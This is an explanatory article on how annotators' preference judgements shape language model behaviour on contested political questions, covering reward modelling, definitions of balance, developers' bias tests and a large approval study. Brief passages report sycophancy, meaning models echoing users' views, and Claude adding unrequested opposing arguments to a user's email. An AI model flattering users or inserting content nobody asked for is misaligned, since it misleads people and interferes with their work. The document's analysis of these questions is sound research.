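# Whose judgements shape preference data on contested topics in language model training

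## How annotators' choices become a reward signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model is fluent but not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements. An annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that annotators pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the records of the choices are called preference data.

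For many prompts, it hardly matters who the annotators are, since almost everyone prefers a working recipe to a garbled one. It matters more on contested questions, where informed people disagree because their values differ, not only their beliefs about the facts. A different group of annotators might have chosen differently on those questions and so produced a different model. Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators were. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes the collection of this data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Public knowledge therefore comes mostly from research datasets and a few papers in which developers described their own procedures.

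### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest descriptions, explaining how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The resulting model then generated several responses to each new prompt, and an annotator ranked four to nine of them at a time. The researchers split every ranking into pairs, so four ranked responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36.

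They trained a reward model on these pairs. This was a second language model, altered to take in a prompt and a response and return a single number. In the last stage, InstructGPT wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to raise its scores, which are the reward signal. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the annotators' comparisons affected it only through the scores.

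Annotators often give more detail than the training uses. Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option from Anthropic's early work. Before training the reward model, Anthropic reduced each eight-point rating to a record of one chosen and one rejected response. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that every response on the screen may be wrong.

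Even so, subtle habits in annotators' choices can reach the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. They suspected that this was partly because their instructions told annotators to reward epistemic humility. They did not test this, but it is plausible that a preference for caution passed from the written guideline, through annotators' choices and the reward model, into InstructGPT's answers.

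Parts of the procedure have changed since 2022. Language models now do much of the comparing in place of people, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, without anyone's opinion. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Contested questions belong to this category. The formula that turns choices into scores has not changed, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses it to train reward models.

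### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it in two steps. Suppose first that each response has some positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If A has strength 7 and B has strength 3, annotators choose A 70% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the second step writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. This gives

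$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written $\sigma$, of the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. It equals one half when the gap is zero and climbs towards one as the gap grows. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that a win rate implies:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

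A 70% win rate means a gap of about 0.85 between two responses' scores, and a 90% win rate means a gap of about 2.2. Only the gaps are meaningful, because adding five to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. A high score on its own therefore doesn't show that a response is good.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Say that 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 70 choose A. With $d$ for the gap, the penalty that training tries to reduce is

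$$-70 \ln \sigma(d) - 30 \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr),$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which is again a gap of 0.85. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. In practice nobody collects 100 votes on one pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by a single annotator, to save money. The fitted gap then reflects how annotators chose across many similar pairs, and the 70% is a pattern in the data, not the result of a ballot.

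The gap in scores in turn affects how far training moves the language model. Developers typically train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for drifting from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution, in which the ideal trained model produces a response $y$ with a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's score. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.85, a $\beta$ of 1 makes the odds 7 to 3, which matches the annotators' split. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds become $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, and the less popular response almost never appears. Real training never quite reaches this ideal, but the arithmetic shows that a view held by 30% of annotators need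 not appear in close to 30% of a model's answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged this solution so that the language model's own probabilities, measured against those of the starting model, replace the score. Their method, direct preference optimization, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the same chosen and rejected pairs and trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

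### What a single score leaves out

Two hypothetical pools of annotators compare the same responses, A and B. In the first pool, 70% of annotators hold a view that makes them choose A every time, and 30% hold a view that makes them choose B every time. Everyone in the second pool prefers A, but they read carefully in only 40% of cases and toss a coin in the other 60%, so they also choose A 70% of the time (40% plus half of 60%). A reward model fitted to either pool gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B, even though a sizeable minority of the first pool objects to A and nobody in the second does.

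In a divided pool, 70% of annotators always choose one answer and 30% always choose the other. In a careless pool, each annotator chooses the first answer 70% of the time at random. Asking the same person to judge a pair twice would help distinguish the pools, because annotators in the divided pool always repeat their choice, while careless annotators do so only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Asking a second person would not help, because two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time in either pool. Telling the pools apart therefore requires knowing who gave which answer, which a standard reward model does not take as input.

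Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of information hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their framework treats an annotator's identity and random slips the same way, because it averages over both. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists more of what real labels mix together, including fatigue, ambiguity, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values.

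Researchers usually cannot recover the camps afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. InstructGPT's annotators did produce such rankings, but the training objective used them only as pairs. Keeping annotators' identities would also help, but few datasets do. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not use two well-known collections to compare the judgements of different annotator pools. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 came with scores already averaged and no record of who gave them.

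Another remedy is to have the reward model output two numbers for each response, an average score and a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why this does not work with comparisons alone. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the comparisons cannot be used to tell which version is right. The paper fixes the scale with extra labels that place each response above or below two quality thresholds. That makes the spread measurable, although a wide spread could still come from either disagreement between groups of annotators or careless labelling.

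How often annotators divide into real camps is an empirical question, but engineers have tended to assume that they don't. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, lists annotator disagreement among the causes of "annotation errors". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, whose individual labels they obtained and released. They sorted samples of these disagreements by hand and found that more than three quarters had to do with matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

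Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on this data. The models scored the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in an agreed pair, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. In theory, a split among annotators should at least shrink that gap, but in these experiments it had little effect.

### Contested questions, facts and tastes

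Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found between annotators were matters of taste. One person likes a long answer about necklaces and another likes a short one. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can disagree about which poem is better without anyone being mistaken, and a chatbot could give each user the style they like.

Factual questions are different because evidence, rather than a headcount, can in principle settle them. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a factual question, some of them are wrong, and using better-informed annotators would be a sensible remedy.

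Better information would not be enough to settle a contested question. The same is true of disagreements of taste, but on a contested question each side thinks the other is wrong about something, and often one answer has to apply to everyone. A country cannot have a separate weapons policy for each citizen, for example. The boundaries between these kinds of question are not sharp, and many contested questions contain factual ones. The following example and its three candidate responses are constructed for illustration.

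The prompt is: "Should armed forces let AI systems select targets?"

- For: "Yes, armed forces should let AI systems select targets, because software can search sensor data faster than any crew and does not tire or panic. Where it mistakes fewer civilians for combatants than human operators do, refusing to use it costs lives."
- Against: "No, armed forces should not let AI systems select targets, because a decision to kill needs a person who can answer for it. Letting a machine choose who dies denies the victim's dignity, even when it identifies the target correctly."
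- Balanced: "Supporters argue that AI systems could select targets faster and with fewer errors than people, which might spare civilians. Opponents reply that a machine's choice leaves nobody responsible, and that handing over such a decision violates human dignity."

Speed and error rates are factual matters. A good enough trial could show whether a given system confuses civilians with combatants more often than soldiers do, and the result should influence anyone whose view depends on it. Responsibility and dignity are matters of value, so someone who thinks that only a person may decide to kill can accept every figure from the trial and still oppose using the system. The factual part also depends on values, because measuring an error rate requires deciding how to weigh a dead civilian against a missed combatant, which a trial can't settle.

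*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label doesn't record which quality of a response decided the choice. One annotator may choose the answer in favour over the answer against because she believes that machines make fewer mistakes. Another may agree with opponents about mistakes but think that a commander can take responsibility for a machine. A third may just find the answer better written. All three choices enter the dataset as the same record, and each pushes up the score of the answer in favour. Similarly, an annotator may choose the balanced answer because it lays out both cases fairly, or only because it was less objectionable than the one-sided answer beside it.

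## What counts as a balanced answer

Annotators who pick the more balanced of two responses, and the people who write their instructions, need some idea of what balance is. The word covers at least six standards. A response may give each side equal space, include every reasonable position, show no slant that readers notice, or win approval from people on both sides. A model may also treat opposite requests alike, or decline to answer. These standards are easy to confuse because many responses that meet one also meet several others. On some prompts, however, they favour different responses, and training rewards responses that meet whichever standard the annotators or the AI judge apply.

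### Space, coverage and slant

Equal space is the easiest standard to check. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write balanced responses in a fixed format, with one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Both sides liked these responses about equally, but the researchers point out that the format did not guarantee this, since the model might have picked weaker arguments for one side. If a response gave forty words to human dignity as a reason against AI target selection and forty words to saving money as the reason for it, supporters of AI target selection would be right to complain.

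Another standard is coverage. Overton pluralism holds that a response should include every position in the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of this, the OvertonScore, and studied it with 1,208 participants. As Stray and colleagues describe it, the score is the proportion of perspectives within the window that a response includes, so a response that presents three of four reasonable positions gets 0.75. They object that adding a perspective always improves the score, although it may lower another group's approval and make the response harder to read. Somebody also has to decide which positions are inside the window before anyone can calculate the score.

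Perceived slant depends on readers' judgements. Westwood and colleagues (2025) asked people whether model responses favoured Democrats or Republicans, and Harrison (2025) reports that supporters of both parties saw a left-leaning slant. Other researchers use AI judges in place of readers. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers in which 167 people put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

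A rating like this doesn't explain where a slant comes from. Some participants named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for. In 34 of 616 answers, ChatGPT named a better match, usually a Democrat. Such an answer favours one side, but it might also accurately describe which candidate had promised more on childcare.

### Maximum equal approval

A model that declines to answer avoids any slant and is unlikely to change anyone's mind. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that neutrality can't be defined as leaving people's views unchanged. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but the training would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's vote.

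He proposes a different standard, maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray and colleagues later made this precise by asking participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and averaged them within each side to get two approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$. They also tried statements about fairness, bias and whether the response included the participant's own view. Ratings of all these statements correlated strongly, so the exact wording seems to matter little.

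The definition relies on a Pareto frontier. A response is on the frontier if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Below are invented scores for five possible responses to the prompt about letting AI systems select targets.

| Response | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mostly for, with objections | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
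| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Against | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Everything except the refusal is on the frontier. Moving from "mostly for" to "balanced", for example, pleases opponents more but supporters less. Replacing the refusal with the balanced response pleases both sides more, so the refusal is off the frontier. Among the responses on the frontier, Stray and colleagues choose the one with the smallest gap:

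$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x, y) - s_2(x, y) \right|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ on the frontier. Here $y^*$ is the balanced response. The refusal has a smaller gap and no slant at all, but it is not a candidate, because both sides could have had something they liked better. Without the frontier, the formula would favour any response that both sides disliked equally.

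The gap in approval between the two sides is only one way to measure inequality. A researcher could instead pick the response with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. In theory, this rule picks the same response as choosing the smallest gap if the frontier is continuous and each side has some responses it likes more than the other side does. The frontier then crosses the line of equal approval at exactly one point, which both rules select.

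In practice researchers can only test a few responses, and the rules can select different ones. Suppose one response has approval scores of 0.80 from one side and 0.60 from the other, and the only alternative scores 0.55 and 0.61. Minimising the gap selects the alternative, which lowers the first side's approval by 0.25 and raises the second's by 0.01. Maximising the approval of the less satisfied side selects the first response, since 0.60 is higher than 0.55. Stray and colleagues report that different rules gave similar results on their data.

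### Teaching annotators to recognise neutrality

Stray describes maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors describe disputes without taking part in them. But Wikipedia asks editors to give each view weight in proportion to its support and to avoid a false impression of parity, whereas under maximum equal approval an answer should please both sides equally, regardless of their size or the quality of their evidence. Stray and colleagues mention approval in proportion to each side's size as a possible variant.

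Researchers at Google applied the policy more directly, by teaching it to annotators. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset of 300 queries with human-written answers, covering 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, including gun regulation, artificial intelligence and overseas drone strikes. Four writers wrote the answers, some intended to be neutral and others blatantly one-sided, and criticised one another's drafts. They found the one-sided answers much quicker to write.

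Fourteen annotators then scored the answers for neutrality from 0 to 5. Four were company experts and ten were outside annotators based in the United States. The outside annotators read Wikipedia's definition. The researchers split them into two groups, and each group trained on one half of the dataset and scored the other. Three to five annotators scored each answer, and the researchers classed it as neutral if its average score was at least 3.

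Annotators' verdicts on whether an answer was neutral were about 91% accurate, measured against the pooled scores. That is high for a judgement about politics, but the annotators had practised and most of the answers were easy to judge. About 29% averaged 1 or less, a band for answers that covered only one perspective or used insulting language, and 44% averaged 4 or more. The 91% therefore measures how consistently people can apply a definition they have been taught, mostly to clear cases. Untrained annotators might have disagreed more. An annotator with strong views on guns could also score an answer as neutral under the policy while disliking it, so a neutrality score is different from the approval that Stray and colleagues asked for.

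The policy the annotators learned also differed somewhat from Wikipedia's. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to build empathy between people who disagree, so they let an answer present a widespread moral position on equal ground with peer-reviewed studies. They describe this as a stark contrast with the goal of an encyclopedia. Answers also had to be informative to pass. Those that were "neutral but not informative" scored between 2 and 3 on their scale, just short of a pass, and a polite refusal would probably score in the same range.

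The researchers then used these scores to train a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model. They first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers, then trained it further against a reward model fitted to all 300. An AI judge classed about 99% of the resulting answers as neutral, compared with about 80% when PaLM 2 was only instructed to be neutral. The trained model did just as well on 30 topics outside the dataset. Fourteen people's judgements of 300 answers were therefore enough to shape how a model handled questions that none of them had scored. Hoffmann and colleagues say they leave open how neutrality should be defined.

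### What the developers' tests count as balance

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of political bias, and the tests measure different things. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. According to MediaPost, a trade publication, this means in practice that ChatGPT should not present political opinions as its own, emphasise one side where several perspectives are warranted, amplify the user's slant with emotional language, refuse political requests or invalidate the user. AINews reports that OpenAI also paired each prompt with a reference response that followed the company's own rules for its models. OpenAI therefore decided what a neutral response looks like before grading any responses.

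PulseAugur's news digest *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's 2025 political bias test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It also gives OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That estimate offers limited reassurance because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October 2026, refers to the 2025 test but doesn't give a newer score.

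Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Two one-sided essays would score well if they were equally forceful, but three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

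On this measure of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published a new figure in its October 2026 midterms post. Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99%.

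A model that scores near the top of this scale may not be balanced in every sense. Anthropic asked outside organisations to assess Claude, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 94%, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Two other organisations, the Future of Free Speech and the Collective Intelligence Project, found that Claude sometimes added unrequested opposing arguments, for example in an email supporting a cause. Anthropic's own test separately measures how often responses acknowledge opposing views, and Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. Additions like those in the email raise this rate, so a developer can take them as a sign of balance even when the person writing the email sees them as interference.

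Whether an answer counts as balanced also depends on which AI model judges it. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise. Some of the remaining disagreement was about what balance means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

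Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests for considering only a US liberal-conservative divide, omitting human evaluations, and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance". They also call the tests proprietary, which is unfair to Anthropic because it released its prompts and grading instructions.

Researchers can also use mirror-image prompts to reward almost the opposite behaviour. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the second asks why it believes that they are necessary and even beneficial. An AI judge rates the agreement between the two responses from −2 to 2, and the researchers rescale the average to 0–100. A model scores well if it condemns sweatshops both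 times or defends them both times, and badly if it argues whichever side the prompt suggests. Neutral answers to both prompts count as consistent, and refusing both earns full marks.

GPT-5 scored higher than Llama 4 on Anthropic's test, but on VAL-Bench the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33. The comparison is rough because the prompts and settings differed, but we would expect a reversal if arguing both sides well raises a model's score on one test and lowers it on the other. Claude Opus 4.1 did well on both, scoring 66 on VAL-Bench. This may be because a model has more reason to object to a prompt about its own beliefs than to a request for a persuasive essay.

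### Where the standards disagree

Some questions have more than two sides. One group might want to forbid assisted dying, another to allow it for people who are terminally ill, and a third to allow it for anyone in unbearable suffering. A hypothetical response that presents the case for only the first two positions might get approval scores of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.35 from the three groups, while a longer response that includes all three positions might get 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64.

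The longer response scores higher on coverage because it includes all three positions, while the shorter one includes only two. Under maximum equal approval, the result depends on who counts as a side. If a researcher surveys only the first two groups, the shorter response wins because both prefer it. If the researcher includes the third group and minimises the spread between the highest and lowest scores, the longer response wins. This choice arises in real studies too. Stray and colleagues' definition allows for more than two sides, but for their question on abortion they grouped people who want it legal in all cases with those who want it legal in most. Tests with mirror-image prompts have a similar difficulty, since a middle position has no obvious opposite.

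The standards conflict more when the evidence favours one side. An answer to whether climate change is occurring would mislead people if it gave equal space to yes and no. Wikipedia's rule about proportionate weight avoids this, but an accurate answer could still strike some readers as slanted, or lose the approval of people who reject the facts. VAL-Bench would give full marks to a model that consistently denied climate change. Several researchers leave such questions out. Hoffmann and colleagues excluded topics with a scientific consensus, and Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact.

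Leaving them out is only a partial solution, because people's views on a carbon tax depend partly on what they believe about the climate. Suppose that an accurate response receives approval of 0.80 from supporters of the tax and 0.40 from opponents, and that a response describing climate change as disputed receives 0.65 and 0.60. If these are the only candidates, both are on the frontier, and maximum equal approval selects the less accurate one, which critics would call false balance.

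The military prompt has no scientific consensus and, in many countries, no clear party divide. A middle position is that software may propose targets as long as a person approves each one, but the balanced response from the example above leaves this out. The verdicts in the table are estimates, and the last row uses the invented approval scores.

| Standard | "Against" response | Balanced response | Refusal |
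|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Fails | Passes | Passes, with no space for anyone |
| Coverage of positions | One of three | Two of three | None |
| No perceived party slant | Depends on the readers | Probably passes | Passes |
| Google's neutrality score | Fails | Probably passes | Probably fails as uninformative |
| OpenAI's five faults | Fails | Probably passes | Fails |
| Maximum equal approval | Fails | Passes | Fails |

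Party slant is a poor measure of balance here. If readers don't associate either view with a party, they could rate even the response against AI target selection as unslanted. The standards differ most on the refusal, and they differ further when a model gets a pair of opposing requests, one for AI target selection and one against. A model that refused both would get full marks on VAL-Bench, while Anthropic would record two refusals. A model that argued both sides with equal force would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on VAL-Bench.

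The balanced response does better than the others on most of these standards, but whether it achieves maximum equal approval depends on how real supporters and opponents would rate it. Their ratings could vary by country. Stray and colleagues recruited participants only in the United States, and people in a country that fears an invasion might want a different answer.

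## How people rate balanced and one-sided answers

Findings on what annotators prefer seem to conflict. In studies of answers to political questions, people on opposing sides tend to approve of the balanced ones. But researchers who study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or echo their views, have found that annotators favour responses that agree with the user. Ordinary preference data could therefore teach a model either to be balanced or to take whichever side the user is on, depending on whether annotators mostly prefer balance or agreement.

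### The PARETO experiment

The most detailed evidence about balanced answers comes from Stray and colleagues, who tested their standard of maximum equal approval on 7,434 people in the United States. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control, school vouchers and carbon taxes. Each participant gave their position on four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they then read one prompt and one response, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the response or the AI behind it. This produced 208,152 ratings.

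The 200 prompts, ten for each issue, came almost entirely from Reddit posts, with light edits such as turning a statement into a question. Some were neutral ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?"), and others leaned to one side ("Why isn't affirmative action racist?").

Each prompt had eight responses, for 1,600 in total. Five were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided response for each side, under instructions to state the arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. It then shortened and combined these two into the balanced response. Because the balanced response reused their arguments, comparing it with the one-sided responses comes close to isolating the effect of adding the other side's arguments. The researchers also varied which side came first, limited the length, and removed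 bold text and headings, so that layout would not sway the ratings.

The table gives average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree", and 0.75 means "agree". The conservative side is everyone who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever their general politics. Most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

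| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

People on both sides gave their highest scores to the response that argued their own case. They scored the balanced response only 0.06 lower and the response for the opposing side 0.27 lower. Including both cases therefore slightly lowered ratings from people who would have agreed with a one-sided response, but raised ratings much more from those who would have disagreed with it.

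The balanced response was widely acceptable but rarely either side's favourite. The conservative side gave its highest average rating to the conservative response on 17 of the 20 issues, and the liberal side gave its highest to the liberal response on 14. Each side rated the balanced response highest on only one issue. Preference data often records only the winner, so a balanced response that consistently comes second could earn less reward than its approval scores suggest.

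Four of the five default responses were more popular with the liberal side, and GPT-5.4's had the widest gap. Telling GPT-5.4 to include both perspectives raised conservative approval from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered liberal approval from 0.72 to 0.69. On average, the two sides liked Grok's default response almost equally, but neither liked it much. Liberals liked it more on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives liked it more on others, such as deportation.

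On each of the 20 issues, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best responses on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech scored about 0.70 with each side. Maximum equal approval selects the balanced response on 12 issues, and it selects no other type of response on more than three.

### Where balance lost more approval

Stray and colleagues report that on some issues, balanced responses were much less popular than responses on the participant's own side. The drop was 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services, while the average over all the issues was below 10% for each side. They attribute the large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant who disliked a balanced response on school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". This explanation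 is plausible, although weaker arguments for one side could also have contributed.

The drop in ratings for balanced responses also depended on the wording of the statement. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was on average no more than 2% lower for balanced responses than for one-sided ones. Ratings of fairness and approval were strongly correlated, but a developer who asked annotators which response was fairer would probably collect data more favourable to balance than one who asked which response they approved of.

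Approval from both sides was significantly lower when the prompt was somewhat or very charged than when it was neutral, especially for the default responses. A prompt such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" contains an accusation, and a response has to accept it, dispute it or avoid it. Annotators who see only neutral survey questions do not judge how well a model handles such accusations.

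Participants also had to explain in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers used language models to sort these comments, focusing on responses that a participant rated very high or very low across all seven statements. Participants rated 42% of balanced responses very high and 4% very low, compared with 34% and 14% of one-sided responses. When they liked a balanced response, participants praised its balanced presentation in 66% of comments and mentioned agreement with their own view in 10%. When they liked a one-sided response, the figures were 14% and 36%.

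Complaints about false balance were rare. Participants strongly disliked roughly 150 of the about 3,700 balanced responses they read, and 10% of the comments on those disliked responses, or about 15, made this complaint. Milder objections of the same kind may have gone uncounted, because the researchers did not sort the comments on the 54% of balanced responses with middling ratings. More of the comments on disliked balanced responses, 20%, called them confusing or vague.

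Of the comments on disliked balanced responses, 45% called them one-sided or unbalanced. Some of these readers may have noticed that the arguments for their own side were weaker. Others may have shown the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Either way, an annotator who wants a balanced response can reject one that gives each side equal space.

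### What the PARETO ratings leave open

Each participant saw only one response per issue, so the average scores don't show how often people would have chosen a balanced response over a one-sided one. Suppose that 100 people who support a policy rate both a supportive response and a balanced one on the five-point scale, with each step counted as 0.25. If 24 of them rate the supportive response one step higher and the rest rate the two the same, the supportive response's average is 0.06 higher and it never loses. If 60 rate the balanced response one step higher, 21 rate it four steps lower and 19 rate the two the same, the supportive response's average is still 0.06 higher, but the balanced response wins most comparisons. A gap like the one in PARETO could come from either pattern, but a reward model trained on choices would learn to favour the supportive response in the first case and the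 balanced response in the second.

Participants also judged answers to questions they had not written, and had to imagine that an AI had given those answers. Someone who has just typed out an argument about abortion might be less patient with opposing arguments, particularly if they wanted help rather than a range of opinions.

GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced responses in one format, and a better writer or a looser format might have earned higher ratings. The one-sided responses were unusually blunt because GPT-5.4 had instructions not to attribute arguments to supporters. A response that leaned gently towards the reader's side might have been more popular than either kind. We can't tell from the five default responses, because they differ in many ways besides their lean.

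Stray and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and had to raise the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Participants were mostly women and fairly young, with an average age of 40. The researchers calculated approval separately for each side of each issue, so an uneven political mix would not distort the main scores much. But the participants were all in the United States, and the issues were all domestic.

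### Perceived slant and instructions to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reached a similar conclusion by asking people about slant. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison's article for Stanford's business school, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), reports that participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw it in those of seven.

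One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an argument for abolition that left out victims' families and whether executions deter murder. Participants thought this answer leaned left. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments for both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The models' answers then used more words such as "complex" and "careful", and participants perceived less slant in them, rated them higher in quality and trusted them more. According to Polarization Research Lab, the change in perceived slant was greatest among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future. Because the researchers changed the instructions themselves, these results are better evidence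 of neutral wording's effect on ratings than a comparison of answers that happened to differ in slant would be.

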